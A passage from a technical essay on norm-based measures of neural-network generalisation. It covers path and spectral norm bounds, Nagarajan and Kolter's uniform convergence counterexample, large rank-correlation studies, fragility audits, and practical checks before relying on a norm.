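Suppose a network has two inputs and two hidden units. The first unit has input weights of 1 and 2 and an output weight of 3. The second has input weights of 50 and 50 and an output weight of 0. The L2 norm of all the weights is about 71, almost entirely because of the second unit, which has no effect on the output. The path norm is 1 × 3 + 2 × 3 + 0 + 0 = 9.

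For a network with p inputs, none larger than R in size, and at most k weights along any route, the 2015 paper proves that the Rademacher complexity (how well the class can fit random signs) satisfies

Rad ≤ 2ᵏφR√(ln(2p)/n)

With k = 1, this is the L1 bound for linear functions, up to a constant. The bound does not depend on the network's width, but the factor 2ᵏ is about a million for 20 layers, before accounting for the weights.

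Neyshabur and colleagues also examined the quantity that weight decay penalises, the L2 norm of all the weights together. If this norm is N, and every layer has an equal share of it, then multiplying the layers' norms gives

(N/√k)ᵏ

Weight decay limits the sum of the layers' squared norms, but the scale of the function depends on the product of their norms. If the overall parameter norm is N = 10 and is split equally among the layers, this product is 625 for four layers and about 34 million for 25. With only the sum limited, the number of examples needed provably grows exponentially with depth in the worst case.

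### The product of spectral norms

The spectral norm of a matrix is its largest singular value, which is the most by which the matrix can lengthen any vector. ReLU units never increase the distance between two vectors. Multiplying the spectral norms of all the layers therefore limits how much the network's output can change when its input changes by one unit. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, built a bound on this product:

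error on new data ≤ share of training examples with a margin below M + C · RS/(M√n)

S = s₁s₂⋯sₖ · (Σ (bᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3))^(3/2)

R is again a limit on the L2 norm of the inputs, and C stands for constants and logarithmic factors, one of which contains the width. A further term of about √(ln(1/δ)/n) accounts for the probability δ that the training set is unrepresentative. For layer i, sᵢ is the spectral norm of the weight matrix, and bᵢ is the sum of the L2 norms of each unit's incoming weights. One can also measure the weights as differences from a reference matrix chosen in advance, such as the identity matrix for networks whose layers make small corrections to their input.

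The product grows quickly with depth unless the spectral norms are very close to 1:

| Spectral norm of every layer | 5 layers | 20 layers | 50 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.6 | 6.7 | 117 |
| 1.5 | 7.6 | 3,325 | 638 million |
| 2 | 32 | 1.05 million | 1.1 quadrillion |

When bᵢ is measured from zero, it is never smaller than sᵢ, so the second factor of S is at least k^(3/2), or 89 for 20 layers. If every layer has a spectral norm of 2, S is at least 94 million. With S at that minimum, inputs of length 1, a margin of 10 and a million training examples, the complexity term is about 9,400, leaving out C. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 9 quadrillion examples.

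Multiplying the norms assumes that every layer stretches the same direction as the layer before it. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and multiplies the second by 0.1, and the next does the reverse. Both spectral norms are 2 and their product is 4, but together the layers multiply a vector's length by at most 0.2. The bound can't use this because it must hold for every network with the same norms, including those whose layers do stretch the same direction. Bartlett and colleagues proved that any Rademacher bound for such a class of networks must grow with the product of the norms.

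Even so, the product is somewhat informative. The margins of an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10 looked much the same with true labels as with random ones. After the margins were divided by S, they were clearly smaller for the network trained on random labels, as the theory suggests. Changing the strength of weight decay made no visible difference to these normalised margins.

### Reducing the dependence on depth

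A factor of 2ᵏ also appears in the 2015 bound that uses Frobenius norms (the Frobenius norm of a matrix is the L2 norm of its entries). The proof removes one layer at a time, and each removal introduces a factor of 2.

Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, found a way to make these factors nearly harmless. They put the quantity inside an exponential, removed the layers there, and took the logarithm at the end. The accumulated factor of 2ᵏ then contributes only ln 2ᵏ = k ln 2, and adjusting a free constant in the exponential reduces its effect to a square root:

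Rad ≤ PR(√(2k ln 2) + 1)/√n

Here P is the product of the limits on the layers' Frobenius norms. For 20 layers, the factor that depends explicitly on depth falls from about a million to 6.3.

But P itself usually grows with depth. Golowich and colleagues point out that if every layer has a Frobenius norm of 2, the factor of 2ᵏ returns. Wide layers make this much worse. The 1,000 × 1,000 identity matrix has a spectral norm of 1 but a Frobenius norm of 31.6, so P is 10³⁰ for a network with 20 such layers, even though the network returns any non-negative input unchanged.

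They also derived a bound with no explicit dependence on depth or width. If Γ is a lower limit on the product of the spectral norms, it is roughly

PR√(ln(P/Γ))/n^(1/4)

This works because a deep network can have a small P and a Γ that is not tiny only if many of its layers are close to rank one. A rank-one layer passes on a single number, so the network behaves almost like a shallow network followed by a function of one variable. But halving this bound takes 16 times as many examples, compared with four times for the bound above.

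Spectral norms would avoid the problem with the identity matrix, but Golowich and colleagues proved that a size-independent bound cannot use them alone. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) gives such a bound using the Frobenius norm of only the first layer and spectral norms for the rest. However, for the simpler class on which it builds this result, the number of examples needed for accuracy ε grows exponentially with (B/ε)², where B is the limit on the Frobenius norm. With B = 1 and ε = 0.1, that number is on the order of 2¹⁰⁰.

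### True but uninformative

A bound is vacuous if it permits every possible outcome. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a theorem that limits it to 9,400 is correct but gives no information about the network. The theorems above are all true. An experiment in which a network with huge norms generalises well is consistent with them, but shows that they do not explain the network's success.

Vacuous bounds don't guarantee a correct ranking of networks. If the bounds on two networks' errors are 5,000 and 9,400, the first network may still have the higher error. Whether the ranking is right has to be tested by experiment.

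Some bounds for neural networks are below 1. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, note that these mostly apply to a modified network, such as a compressed one or one with random noise added to its weights. Extending the guarantee to the original network is difficult.

### Where the norm does order models

In linear regression, one can calculate the relationship between norm and error instead of bounding it. *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for linear models and random-feature models, which apply fixed random non-linear functions to the inputs and train only the weights that combine the results.

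The table below applies their formulas to the earlier double descent example, in which the squared length of the true coefficients is 5σ². All entries are in units of σ².

| p/n | Squared norm, no penalty | Error, no penalty | Squared norm, best λ | Error, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.00 | 1.00 | 4.26 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 14.00 | 9.00 | 3.41 | 1.59 |
| 1.1 | 14.55 | 10.45 | 3.02 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 1.89 | 3.11 |
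| 5 | 1.25 | 4.25 | 0.81 | 4.19 |

Without a penalty, the error below p/n = 1 equals the squared norm minus 5, so the norm ranks these models perfectly by error. Above p/n = 1, the error falls as the squared norm rises to 4, which is the squared length of the true coefficients minus σ², and then increases. A very small norm means the model has missed most of the signal.

The relation between norm and test error is clearer in random-feature models. Wang and colleagues fixed the sample at 100 examples and increased the number of features. The test error showed double descent when they plotted it against the number of features, but when they plotted it against the norm, it first followed the classical U-shape. Once there were more features than examples, the norm started to shrink and the error fell with it along a nearly straight line, so the second descent corresponds to a return to smaller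 norms.

The norm alone still cannot predict the error, because the curve passes through the same norm twice, with different errors. In their random-feature experiments, the model with more features than examples had the lower error at any norm that the two branches shared. The order is reversed in the linear example, where a squared norm of 6 goes with an error of 1.00 at p/n = 0.5 but 3.90 at p/n = 1.41. This makes sense because a higher p/n means less data in the linear example, but a larger model with the same data in the random-feature experiments.

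Tuning λ reverses the relationship between norm and error. With the best λ, the error equals 5 minus the squared norm, so the model with the largest coefficients is the most accurate. Because the penalty has removed most of the harmful noise, a larger norm means the model has recovered more of the signal. Wang and colleagues say they do not claim that the L2 norm is the best measure of capacity.

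### Bounds that rise as the error falls

A useful bound should at least fall as the training set grows. Nagarajan and Kolter tested this by training five-layer networks, 1,024 units wide, on handwritten digits. They used stochastic gradient descent with one example per step. To make networks trained on different amounts of data comparable, they stopped each run when 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10.

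The test error fell in proportion to n^(−0.43), but the distance of the weights from their initial values grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of the spectral norms grew in proportion to n. Two bounds based on these quantities, including that of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, grew at least as fast as n^0.68. With ten times as much data, the test error therefore fell to 37% of its previous value, while the bounds became almost five times as large. Even a crude bound based on the number of weights would have fallen in proportion to 1/√n.

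The distance still grew with a larger margin threshold. It also grew when squared error replaced the cross-entropy loss, so the tendency of cross-entropy to enlarge the weights without limit can't be the whole explanation. Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), reports no strong evidence for another possible explanation, that the networks give unusually large margins to the training points and smaller ones everywhere else.

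This growth doesn't always occur, though, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained a ResNet-50 on images of clothing using stochastic gradient descent with momentum, and its path norm fell steadily as they added data. With Adam at the same learning rate, the path norm showed no steady trend. The digit experiments therefore show that these bounds can fail badly under ordinary training, but they don't show that the bounds always fail.

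### A classifier that uniform convergence cannot explain

Nagarajan and Kolter traced the problem to uniform convergence, the technique behind all these bounds. A two-sided uniform convergence bound limits the difference between training error and true error, in either direction, for every function in a class at once. The class can be made smaller by removing functions that training would never choose, but Nagarajan and Kolter constructed an example in which even the smallest possible class does not give a useful bound.

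Each input has two parts. The first is the signal, 2yu, where y is the class, +1 or −1, and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n for a training set of n examples. The second is noise, with D coordinates drawn independently from a Gaussian with variance 32/D. A linear classifier starts with zero weights and takes one gradient step for each training example, adding y times the input to its weights. The weights on the signal become 2nu, and the weights on the noise become the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its example's y.

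The table shows how much each part adds to the score of the correct class if D = 1,024n:

| | Signal | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | 32 ± 1 | 36 |
| New example | 4 | 0 ± 1 | 4 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | −32 ± 1 | −28 |

The signal adds 2nu · 2u = 4 for every example. The weights also contain a copy of each training example's noise, which adds the noise's squared length, 32, when that example is classified. A new example's noise has no copy in the weights, so it adds only a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier therefore gets almost every new example right, since an error requires this amount to be four standard deviations from its mean. A larger D makes errors even rarer.

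Reversing the sign of every noise vector in the training set produces a data set exactly as probable as the original, because Gaussian noise is symmetric. But the classifier gets every example in the reversed set wrong, even though its true error is almost zero.

A uniform convergence bound may exclude a small fraction δ of all possible training sets, but it has to exclude the same ones for every classifier. It can't exclude all the reversed sets, because each is also an ordinary training set that produces its own classifier. Some classifier and its reversed set therefore always remain, so the bound has to be close to 1, even though every classifier left in the class has a tiny test error.

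A norm bound shows the same failure in numbers. The weights have a norm of about 6√n, the inputs have a length of about √32, and the training margin is 36. The norm term is therefore

6√n · √32/(36√n) ≈ 0.94

The growth of the norm exactly cancels the benefit of more data.

Nagarajan and Kolter found similar behaviour in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. The test error fell roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of training points. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label, the network misclassified all of them. They conjecture that large networks generally learn a boundary that is simple overall but has tiny distortions around the training points. These distortions hardly affect the error on new data, but they make uniform convergence bounds too loose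 to explain it.

### Replies to the construction

Nagarajan and Kolter note that their theorem covers only two-sided bounds, although they show that PAC-Bayes bounds, a common family of one-sided bounds, fail here too. They also note that the theorem does not rule out that uniform convergence works for networks trained with weight decay.

Jeffrey Negrea, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy replied in 2020 that uniform convergence can still be part of the explanation. They apply it to a simpler substitute for the learned classifier, then separately bound the difference between the two. In the example, a natural substitute keeps the weights on the signal and sets the weights on the noise to zero. It has few parameters, so an ordinary bound applies to it. Restoring the noise weights changes a new example's score by an amount with a standard deviation of 1, which is rarely enough to outweigh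 a signal of 4. This explains why the original classifier generalises, but bounding the difference depends on knowing how the noise behaves.

Also in 2020, Lijia Zhou, Danica Sutherland and Nathan Srebro instead restricted the comparison to functions that have zero training error on the data set in question. A classifier that gets every example in the reversed set wrong does not fit that set, so the restriction excludes the troublesome pair. For a linear regression problem with many weak noise predictors, they showed that uniform convergence restricted in this way explains why the minimum-norm interpolator predicts well, while two-sided uniform convergence over the norm ball cannot.

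Both replies accept that a limit on the norm is not enough by itself, and neither disputes the theorem. Each adds either information about the noise or the fact that the model fits its training data perfectly.

### Why no bound can be tight everywhere

A general obstacle limits what a better norm can achieve. In 2023 Michael Gastpar and colleagues showed, as Zhang and Louis summarise it, that no bound can be uniformly tight in overparameterised settings. A uniformly tight bound is close to the true error for every learning method and every source of data.

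An example shows the difficulty for any bound calculated from the training set and the learned function, including every bound based on a norm or margin. Suppose coin flips decide the correct labels of a million inputs, and a learning method trains on 1,000 of them. One method memorises those 1,000 labels and guesses the rest at random, so its error is about 50%. Another has a built-in preference for the labelling that happens to be correct, so it returns that labelling and makes no errors.

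In both cases, the learned function looks like a random labelling that agrees with the training set, and you can't tell from the function and the training data which method produced it. A valid bound has to allow an error of about 50% for the first method, so it has to allow the same error for the second, which makes it useless.

A tight bound therefore needs assumptions about the data or the learning method. The formulas for linear regression can give the error almost exactly because they assume that the linear model is correct and that the noise variance is known. Nobody knows as much about the images or text used to train large networks.

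## Testing whether a norm tracks generalisation in trained networks

A norm can be useful even when the bound built on it is vacuous, as long as networks with smaller norms tend to generalise better. To test this, researchers train many networks with different combinations of settings such as depth, learning rate and weight decay. They train each network until it reaches the same low training loss, because otherwise the training loss alone could predict part of the generalisation gap. They then rank the networks by the norm and by the gap, and compare the two rankings.

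Kendall's rank correlation, τ, measures how well two rankings agree. A pair of networks agrees if the one with the larger norm also has the larger gap. Subtracting the number of disagreeing pairs from the number of agreeing pairs, and dividing by the total, gives a score between −1 and 1. A norm unrelated to the gap scores about 0. Here is an invented example:

| Network | Layers | Learning rate | Norm | Gap |
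|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.01 | 10 | 5% |
| B | 4 | 0.1 | 12 | 3% |
| C | 8 | 0.01 | 15 | 8% |
| D | 8 | 0.1 | 20 | 6% |

The norm and the gap give the same order for four of the six pairs and opposite orders for A–B and C–D, so τ = (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. This weak positive correlation comes only from the difference in depth. Between networks of the same depth, the one with the larger norm has the smaller gap.

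A stricter score compares only pairs of networks that differ in a single setting. The pairs that differ in learning rate (A–B and C–D) give τ = −1, and those that differ in depth (A–C and B–D) give τ = 1. The average over the two settings is 0.

### Average scores over thousands of networks

The controlled average comes from the first large study of this kind, by Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They tested 40 measures on 2,187 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of three values for each of seven settings. Repeated runs and a second set of images, of house numbers, brought the total to more than 10,000 networks. The main results on CIFAR-10 were:

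| Measure | τ over all pairs | Controlled average |
|---|---|---|
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| L2 norm of the weights | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Number of parameters | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Distance from the initial weights | −0.26 | −0.34 |
| Bound based on spectral norms | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Sharpness relative to weight size | 0.48 | 0.52 |

Sharpness is how much perturbing the weights raises the loss. No measure could be expected to score 1, because chance differences between runs affect the gaps. For comparison, ranking the networks by their true gaps plus random noise of 2 percentage points scored 0.71 and 0.49.

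The spectral bound ranked the networks largely backwards. Deeper networks generalised better in this study, but the bound contains a product over layers, which tends to grow with depth, and it scored −0.91 when only depth changed. The L2 norm had a similar problem with dropout, which switches off random units during training. More dropout usually narrows the generalisation gap, but it seems to have increased the norm, which scored −0.52 when only dropout changed.

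When only λ changed, the L2 norm scored 0.12, even though weight decay acts on it directly. Ranking the same networks by λ itself scored 0.74, so λ was much more informative than the norm.

The path norm had a positive score for all seven settings, but its score of 0.93 for depth raised its average considerably. The other six scores average 0.21. Even a high score would not show that a small norm causes good generalisation, since changing a setting can affect the norm and the generalisation gap separately.

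### Worst cases instead of averages

If a measure is right about nine kinds of change and always wrong about the tenth, its average error is only 10%, so the average hides a complete failure. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, argued that a theory of generalisation should hold for every change it is meant to cover, and scored each measure by its worst case.

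In each comparison, two groups of ten networks differed in one setting, such as two layers versus three. Dziugaite and colleagues discarded comparisons in which the difference in generalisation was too small to distinguish from noise. With 24 measures, this produced about 1.6 million rankings of pairs. Every measure ranked all the pairs in the wrong order in at least one comparison.

Rejecting a measure for one failure among thousands of comparisons is a harsh standard, and the results for each setting are more useful. Norms predicted the effect of the learning rate better than other measures did. Most measures also predicted the effect of more training data, although the product of the layers' Frobenius norms sometimes grew with the training set in small networks. Every measure failed in at least some comparisons when depth or width changed. Width had so little effect on generalisation that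 only 328 of 4,000 comparisons showed a difference larger than the noise. Jiang and colleagues had not filtered out comparisons within the noise, so their scores for width partly reflect chance differences.

The two studies agree that the path norm does fairly well on average and spectral norms do badly, but they disagree about depth. The path norm had its best score in the earlier study when depth changed, whereas Dziugaite and colleagues found that no measure did much better than chance on average when depth changed on CIFAR-10. Most of the earlier networks used dropout and the later ones did not, which may be enough to explain the difference. Whatever the reason, a measure's high score in one collection of networks is weak evidence that it will score well in another.

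Dziugaite and colleagues use a support vector machine to explain why a norm can predict well and then fail. This linear classifier has the smallest norm among those that give every training example a margin of at least 1. Its norm is large when the classes lie close together, so the norm indicates how hard the data are to separate. But doubling the weights after training doubles the norm without changing any predictions. The norm depends on both the data and the training method, so it may stop being informative if the method changes.

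### One recipe or several

More recent tests also show that how well a norm predicts generalisation depends on which networks are tested. *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality* (2026) trained networks with 180 combinations of settings on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The L2 norm of all the weights predicted only 22% of the variation in test accuracy, yet it was the best of the five measures listed. However, accuracy ranged from 91.1% to 98.6%, so there wasn't much variation to predict.

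Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, got much better results by combining a norm with sharpness. They compared two networks only if one had both the lower norm and the lower sharpness, and counted how often that network nevertheless had the larger gap. Guessing would be wrong half the time. One of their norms was the usual L2 norm of the weights. Another, the function norm, was the size of the network's outputs on a fixed set of examples, after subtracting the average output across classes. With sharpness measured over fairly large perturbations, the error rates were:

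| Networks compared | Norm of the weights | Function norm |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| VGG-13 | 6.0% | 2.8% |
| Four architectures pooled | 29.9% | 2.1% |
| Architectures and optimisers pooled | 27.0% | 6.6% |
| WideResNet without batch normalisation | 40.0% | 31.3% |

Within a single architecture trained by stochastic gradient descent, the norm of the weights usually tracked generalisation well. Cheng and colleagues suggest that weight decay keeps the layers' scales balanced, so arbitrary rescaling matters less. When they pooled architectures, the error rate rose to almost 30%. In the last row, neither norm worked well even within one recipe, and the reason is unknown.

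The function norm avoids the rescaling problem because it depends only on outputs. Some of its success may come from Cheng and colleagues measuring the generalisation gap in loss rather than error rate. With cross-entropy, larger outputs increase the loss from each confident mistake, so they can widen the gap in loss even if the number of mistakes stays the same.

Cheng and colleagues add that a norm can work well as a penalty even if it is useless for ranking networks from different runs.

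### The fragility audit

Switching optimisers or moderately adjusting the learning rate usually changes test error little. Zhang and Louis argue that a measure of generalisation should be about as stable, and they call a measure fragile if small changes in training alter it greatly while test error barely changes.

The main example was the path norm of a ResNet-50 trained on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images. With stochastic gradient descent, momentum and a learning rate of 0.01, the norm started at about 100,000. Switching to Adam at the same learning rate reduced it to about 0.1. Lowering Adam's learning rate to 0.001 raised it to between 100,000 and a million, and it then fell by four orders of magnitude as the training set grew. Test error was similar in all three cases.

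A millionfold change is far from typical, however. Zhang and Louis also trained three architectures on two data sets with seven learning rates, two optimisers and two stopping rules. They then took pairs of runs whose test errors were within one percentage point of each other and calculated the ratio between the two values of each measure. The median ratios were roughly:

| Measure | Larger value divided by smaller |
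|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 1 |
| Inverse margin | 1.2 |
| L2 norm of the weights | 2.4 |
| Path norm | 2.9 |
| Distance from the initial weights | 4.1 |
| Product of spectral norms | 3 × 10²⁸ |

The product is so unstable because small changes multiply across layers. A good measure of complexity has to be stable, but stability is not enough. The number of parameters is perfectly stable, yet Zhang and Louis note that it is a poor measure of complexity for modern networks.

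The next test was whether a measure stops changing once the network has fitted its training data. With stochastic gradient descent, training accuracy reached 100% at about epoch 27, when the path norm was near 500, and the norm then slowly declined. With Adam at the same learning rate, the path norm rose from about 0.01 to 1 and was still rising after accuracy reached 100% at about epoch 114. The L2 norm of the weights also kept growing under Adam but stayed flat under stochastic gradient descent. A likely reason is that cross-entropy tends to keep enlarging the weights, and Adam seems to amplify this.

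In their audit, Zhang and Louis also made the data harder by giving wrong labels to a growing share of 10,000 training images, which raises the test error. With stochastic gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.001, the path norm was between 10,000 and 100,000 and fell as the share of wrong labels grew. At a learning rate of 0.1, it was close to zero and rose. With Adam, a tenfold change in the learning rate was enough to reverse the trend.

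Another measure failed less obviously. It divides the L2 norm of the weights by the amount of random noise that can be added to them before training accuracy drops. Settings affected it less than they affected the path norm, but it had nearly the same value for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, even though the test errors on the three clearly differed.

A more extreme version of this test shuffled the pixels. Rearranging every image in the same way left the test error at about 3%, because a fully connected network has no built-in notion of which pixels are neighbours. Shuffling the training and test images independently at random made the task unlearnable, with an error of about 50%. The path norm in this version ranged from 0.1 to 6.6, depending on the optimiser and stopping rule, and some of these values were lower than those for intact images.

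Zhang and Louis extended Li and Arora's result about exponentially rising learning rates so that they could inflate the weights of a scale-invariant network without changing its predictions. The path norm rose by many orders of magnitude while the test error stayed at about 10%. This is stronger evidence against the path norm than the optimiser comparisons, because the function is provably the same. In those comparisons, a defender of norms could argue that different optimisers find different functions and that a measure should reflect this, since two networks with the same test error can still make different mistakes. Zhang and Louis accept that optimisers can matter.

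### A measure that ignores the trained weights

The measure that did best in the audit doesn't use the trained weights at all. Valle-Pérez and Louis introduced it in 2020. It starts from the probability P that a network with random weights, before any training, gives the correct label for all n training examples. For two classes, it limits the error ε on new data by

−ln(1 − ε) < (ln(1/P) + ln n + 2 ln(1/δ))/(n − 1)

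where δ sets the confidence level. Suppose there are 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01. If the labels are random, P is about 2^(−10,000) and the bound is 50%, which is exactly right. If the labels follow a pattern that random networks produce more often, with P = e^(−1,000), the bound is about 10%.

In the audit, this bound rose steadily with the share of wrong labels. It ranked MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 correctly, and it fell along with test error as the training sets grew. For the fully connected network, it was 0.142 for intact and consistently shuffled images and 0.532 for the unlearnable version.

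Unlike a norm, the measure depends only on the architecture and the data, so it automatically passes the tests of optimiser, learning rate and drift. For the same reason, it can't show which of two trained networks is better or whether weight decay helped. It applies to a function drawn at random from those that fit the data, not to the particular network someone trained. Calculating P also requires an approximation that treats the network as infinitely wide. Zhang and Louis point out that this leaves out feature learning, the way a network develops useful internal representations during training.

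### Why one norm levels off while another grows

Linear regression offers a possible explanation for the path norm's changing trends. The Lr norm generalises the L1 and L2 norms:

(Σ |βⱼ|^r)^(1/r)

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Closed-form ℓ_r norm scaling with data for overparameterized linear regression*, considered data with more predictors than examples. Of all the coefficients that fit the data exactly, they took those with the smallest Lp norm, where p is an exponent between 1 and 2, not the number of predictors. They asked how the other norms of these coefficients change as the number of examples, n, grows.

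The answer depends on whether r is above 2(p − 1). Once there are enough data, norms with r above this threshold level off, and those with r below it keep growing. A rough derivation takes three steps:

1. The size of each coefficient is roughly proportional to |xⱼᵀy|^(1/(p−1)), where xⱼ is the column of that predictor.
2. For a predictor that matters, xⱼᵀy grows in proportion to n. For an irrelevant one, it grows only like √n. Relative to the real coefficients, the irrelevant ones therefore shrink like n^(−1/(2(p−1))).
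3. The theorem assumes that the number of predictors grows in proportion to n, so the number of irrelevant coefficients does too. Their combined Lr norm is proportional to n^(1/r − 1/(2(p−1))).

The exponent in the last step is positive if r is below 2(p − 1), so the many tiny coefficients eventually dominate the norm. Above that threshold, their contribution fades, leaving only that of the real coefficients.

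With p = 1.75, for example, the threshold is 1.5. The L1 norm grows like n^(1/3), so a thousand times as much data makes it ten times as large, while the L1.75 norm of the same coefficients levels off. Someone who tracked only the L1 norm would conclude that the model was becoming more complex.

The threshold applies only after a transition, which can take many examples to reach. In simulations with 50,000 predictors, only one of which mattered, the transition occurred at about 1,400 examples for p = 1.5. For p = 1.9, it did not occur within the range tested, and the norms grew roughly in proportion to √n throughout.

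Training settings can have a similar effect to choosing p, even though nobody sets p when training a network. Zhang and Louis tested this in diagonal linear networks, which write each coefficient as a product of parameters, like β = uv earlier. Small initial weights acted like a p close to 1, and large ones like a p close to 2. The learning rate also mattered. With very noisy outcomes, the L1.1 norm rose and then relaxed towards a plateau at a learning rate of 0.001, but rose over the whole range at 0.1.

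Zhang and Louis suggest that something similar may have happened to the path norm of the ResNet-50. This is only an analogy so far, because the theorem assumes squared error, an exact fit and independent Gaussian predictors, and doesn't cover classification or non-linear networks.

### When a good fit requires an infinite norm

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, proved that training can fail to keep any norm small, even in a very small problem. In linear regression, gradient descent from zero finds the solution with the smallest L2 norm, and many researchers had expected neural networks to have an equivalent.

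The task is to fill in the missing entry x of a matrix:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | x | 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 0 |

The model is a product of two or more matrices, which is a neural network without non-linear units. Gradient descent adjusts these matrices until their product matches the three known entries. The product's L2 norm, spectral norm and sum of singular values are all smallest when the unknown entry x is 0.

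Gradient descent often goes the other way, because of the determinant. Any exact fit has a determinant of x · 0 − 1 · 1 = −1. But with very small steps and balanced initial factors, the determinant of the product never changes sign. It starts out positive for half of all random initialisations and then has to stay positive. Write w for the model's current value of the entry that should be 0. Once the two entries of 1 are nearly right, a positive determinant requires

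xw − 1 > 0

so the size of x must exceed 1/|w|. When w has fallen to 0.01, x is already above 100 in size. As the fit improves further, w approaches zero and x grows without limit, and every possible norm of the matrix grows with it.

Meanwhile, the matrix gets simpler in another sense, because it approaches rank one, where its rows are multiples of each other. When x is large, its singular values are approximately |x| and 1/|x|, so the second is negligible. At x = 0, both singular values are 1, which is as far from rank one as this problem allows.

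Whether a large x is a good prediction depends on the true matrix. Suppose the true matrix has rank one, with rows (100, 1) and (1, 0.01), but someone recorded 0.01 as 0. The missing entry is then 100, so the smallest-norm answer of 0 is badly wrong. If the missing entry is instead 0, the smallest-norm answer is correct and gradient descent ends up far from it.

Razin and Cohen's proof that the training loss reaches zero covers only two factors whose product starts as a small positive multiple of the identity matrix, but the loss also approached zero in their experiments with random initial weights and more factors. The growth of x is also limited if the last known entry is not exactly zero. If that entry is 0.01, the argument shows only that x moves towards about 100. An L2 penalty on the factors would also keep x finite. The example therefore rules out a general law that gradient descent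 minimises a norm, but it does not show that norms usually diverge. Razin and Cohen suggest rank as a better description of what training minimises, an idea that *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) develops further.

### Checking a norm before relying on it

Before using a norm to compare networks, researchers should run a few checks. The last three correspond to the minimum stress test that Zhang and Louis want reported for every new measure.

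1. Compare only networks with the same architecture, data set, optimiser, learning-rate schedule and stopping rule. A lower norm under a different recipe is not evidence of better generalisation.
2. Rescale a trained network without changing its function. In a ReLU network without normalisation, multiply one unit's input weights and bias by 10 and divide its output weights by 10. If a layer feeds into a normalisation layer, multiply all its weights and biases by 10. A measure that changes can differ between two networks because of scale alone.
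3. Retrain with another optimiser and with a learning rate ten times as large or small, using several random seeds. The measure should not move much more than the held-out error does.
4. Train on data with some wrong labels, or on harder data. The measure should rise with the held-out error, and it should do so at more than one learning rate.
5. Keep training after the training accuracy reaches 100%. If the measure drifts while the held-out error stays the same, compare networks only at a fixed point, such as the first epoch with perfect training accuracy.

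The L2 norm of the weights fails the second check by construction, but Cheng and colleagues found that it can still rank networks within one recipe. A failed check therefore only limits where a measure applies. Even within one recipe, the ranking needs confirming on a sample of networks with known held-out errors.

Held-out data are usually a better choice than a norm for estimating generalisation. With 10,000 held-out examples and an error rate of 5%, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.2 percentage points, whatever the architecture or optimiser. The examples must come from the same source as the data the network will be used on, and anyone who uses them to choose among many networks needs a second held-out set to estimate the chosen network's error. Most of the checks above require held-out errors, so someone who can validate a norm already has a more direct measure of generalisation.
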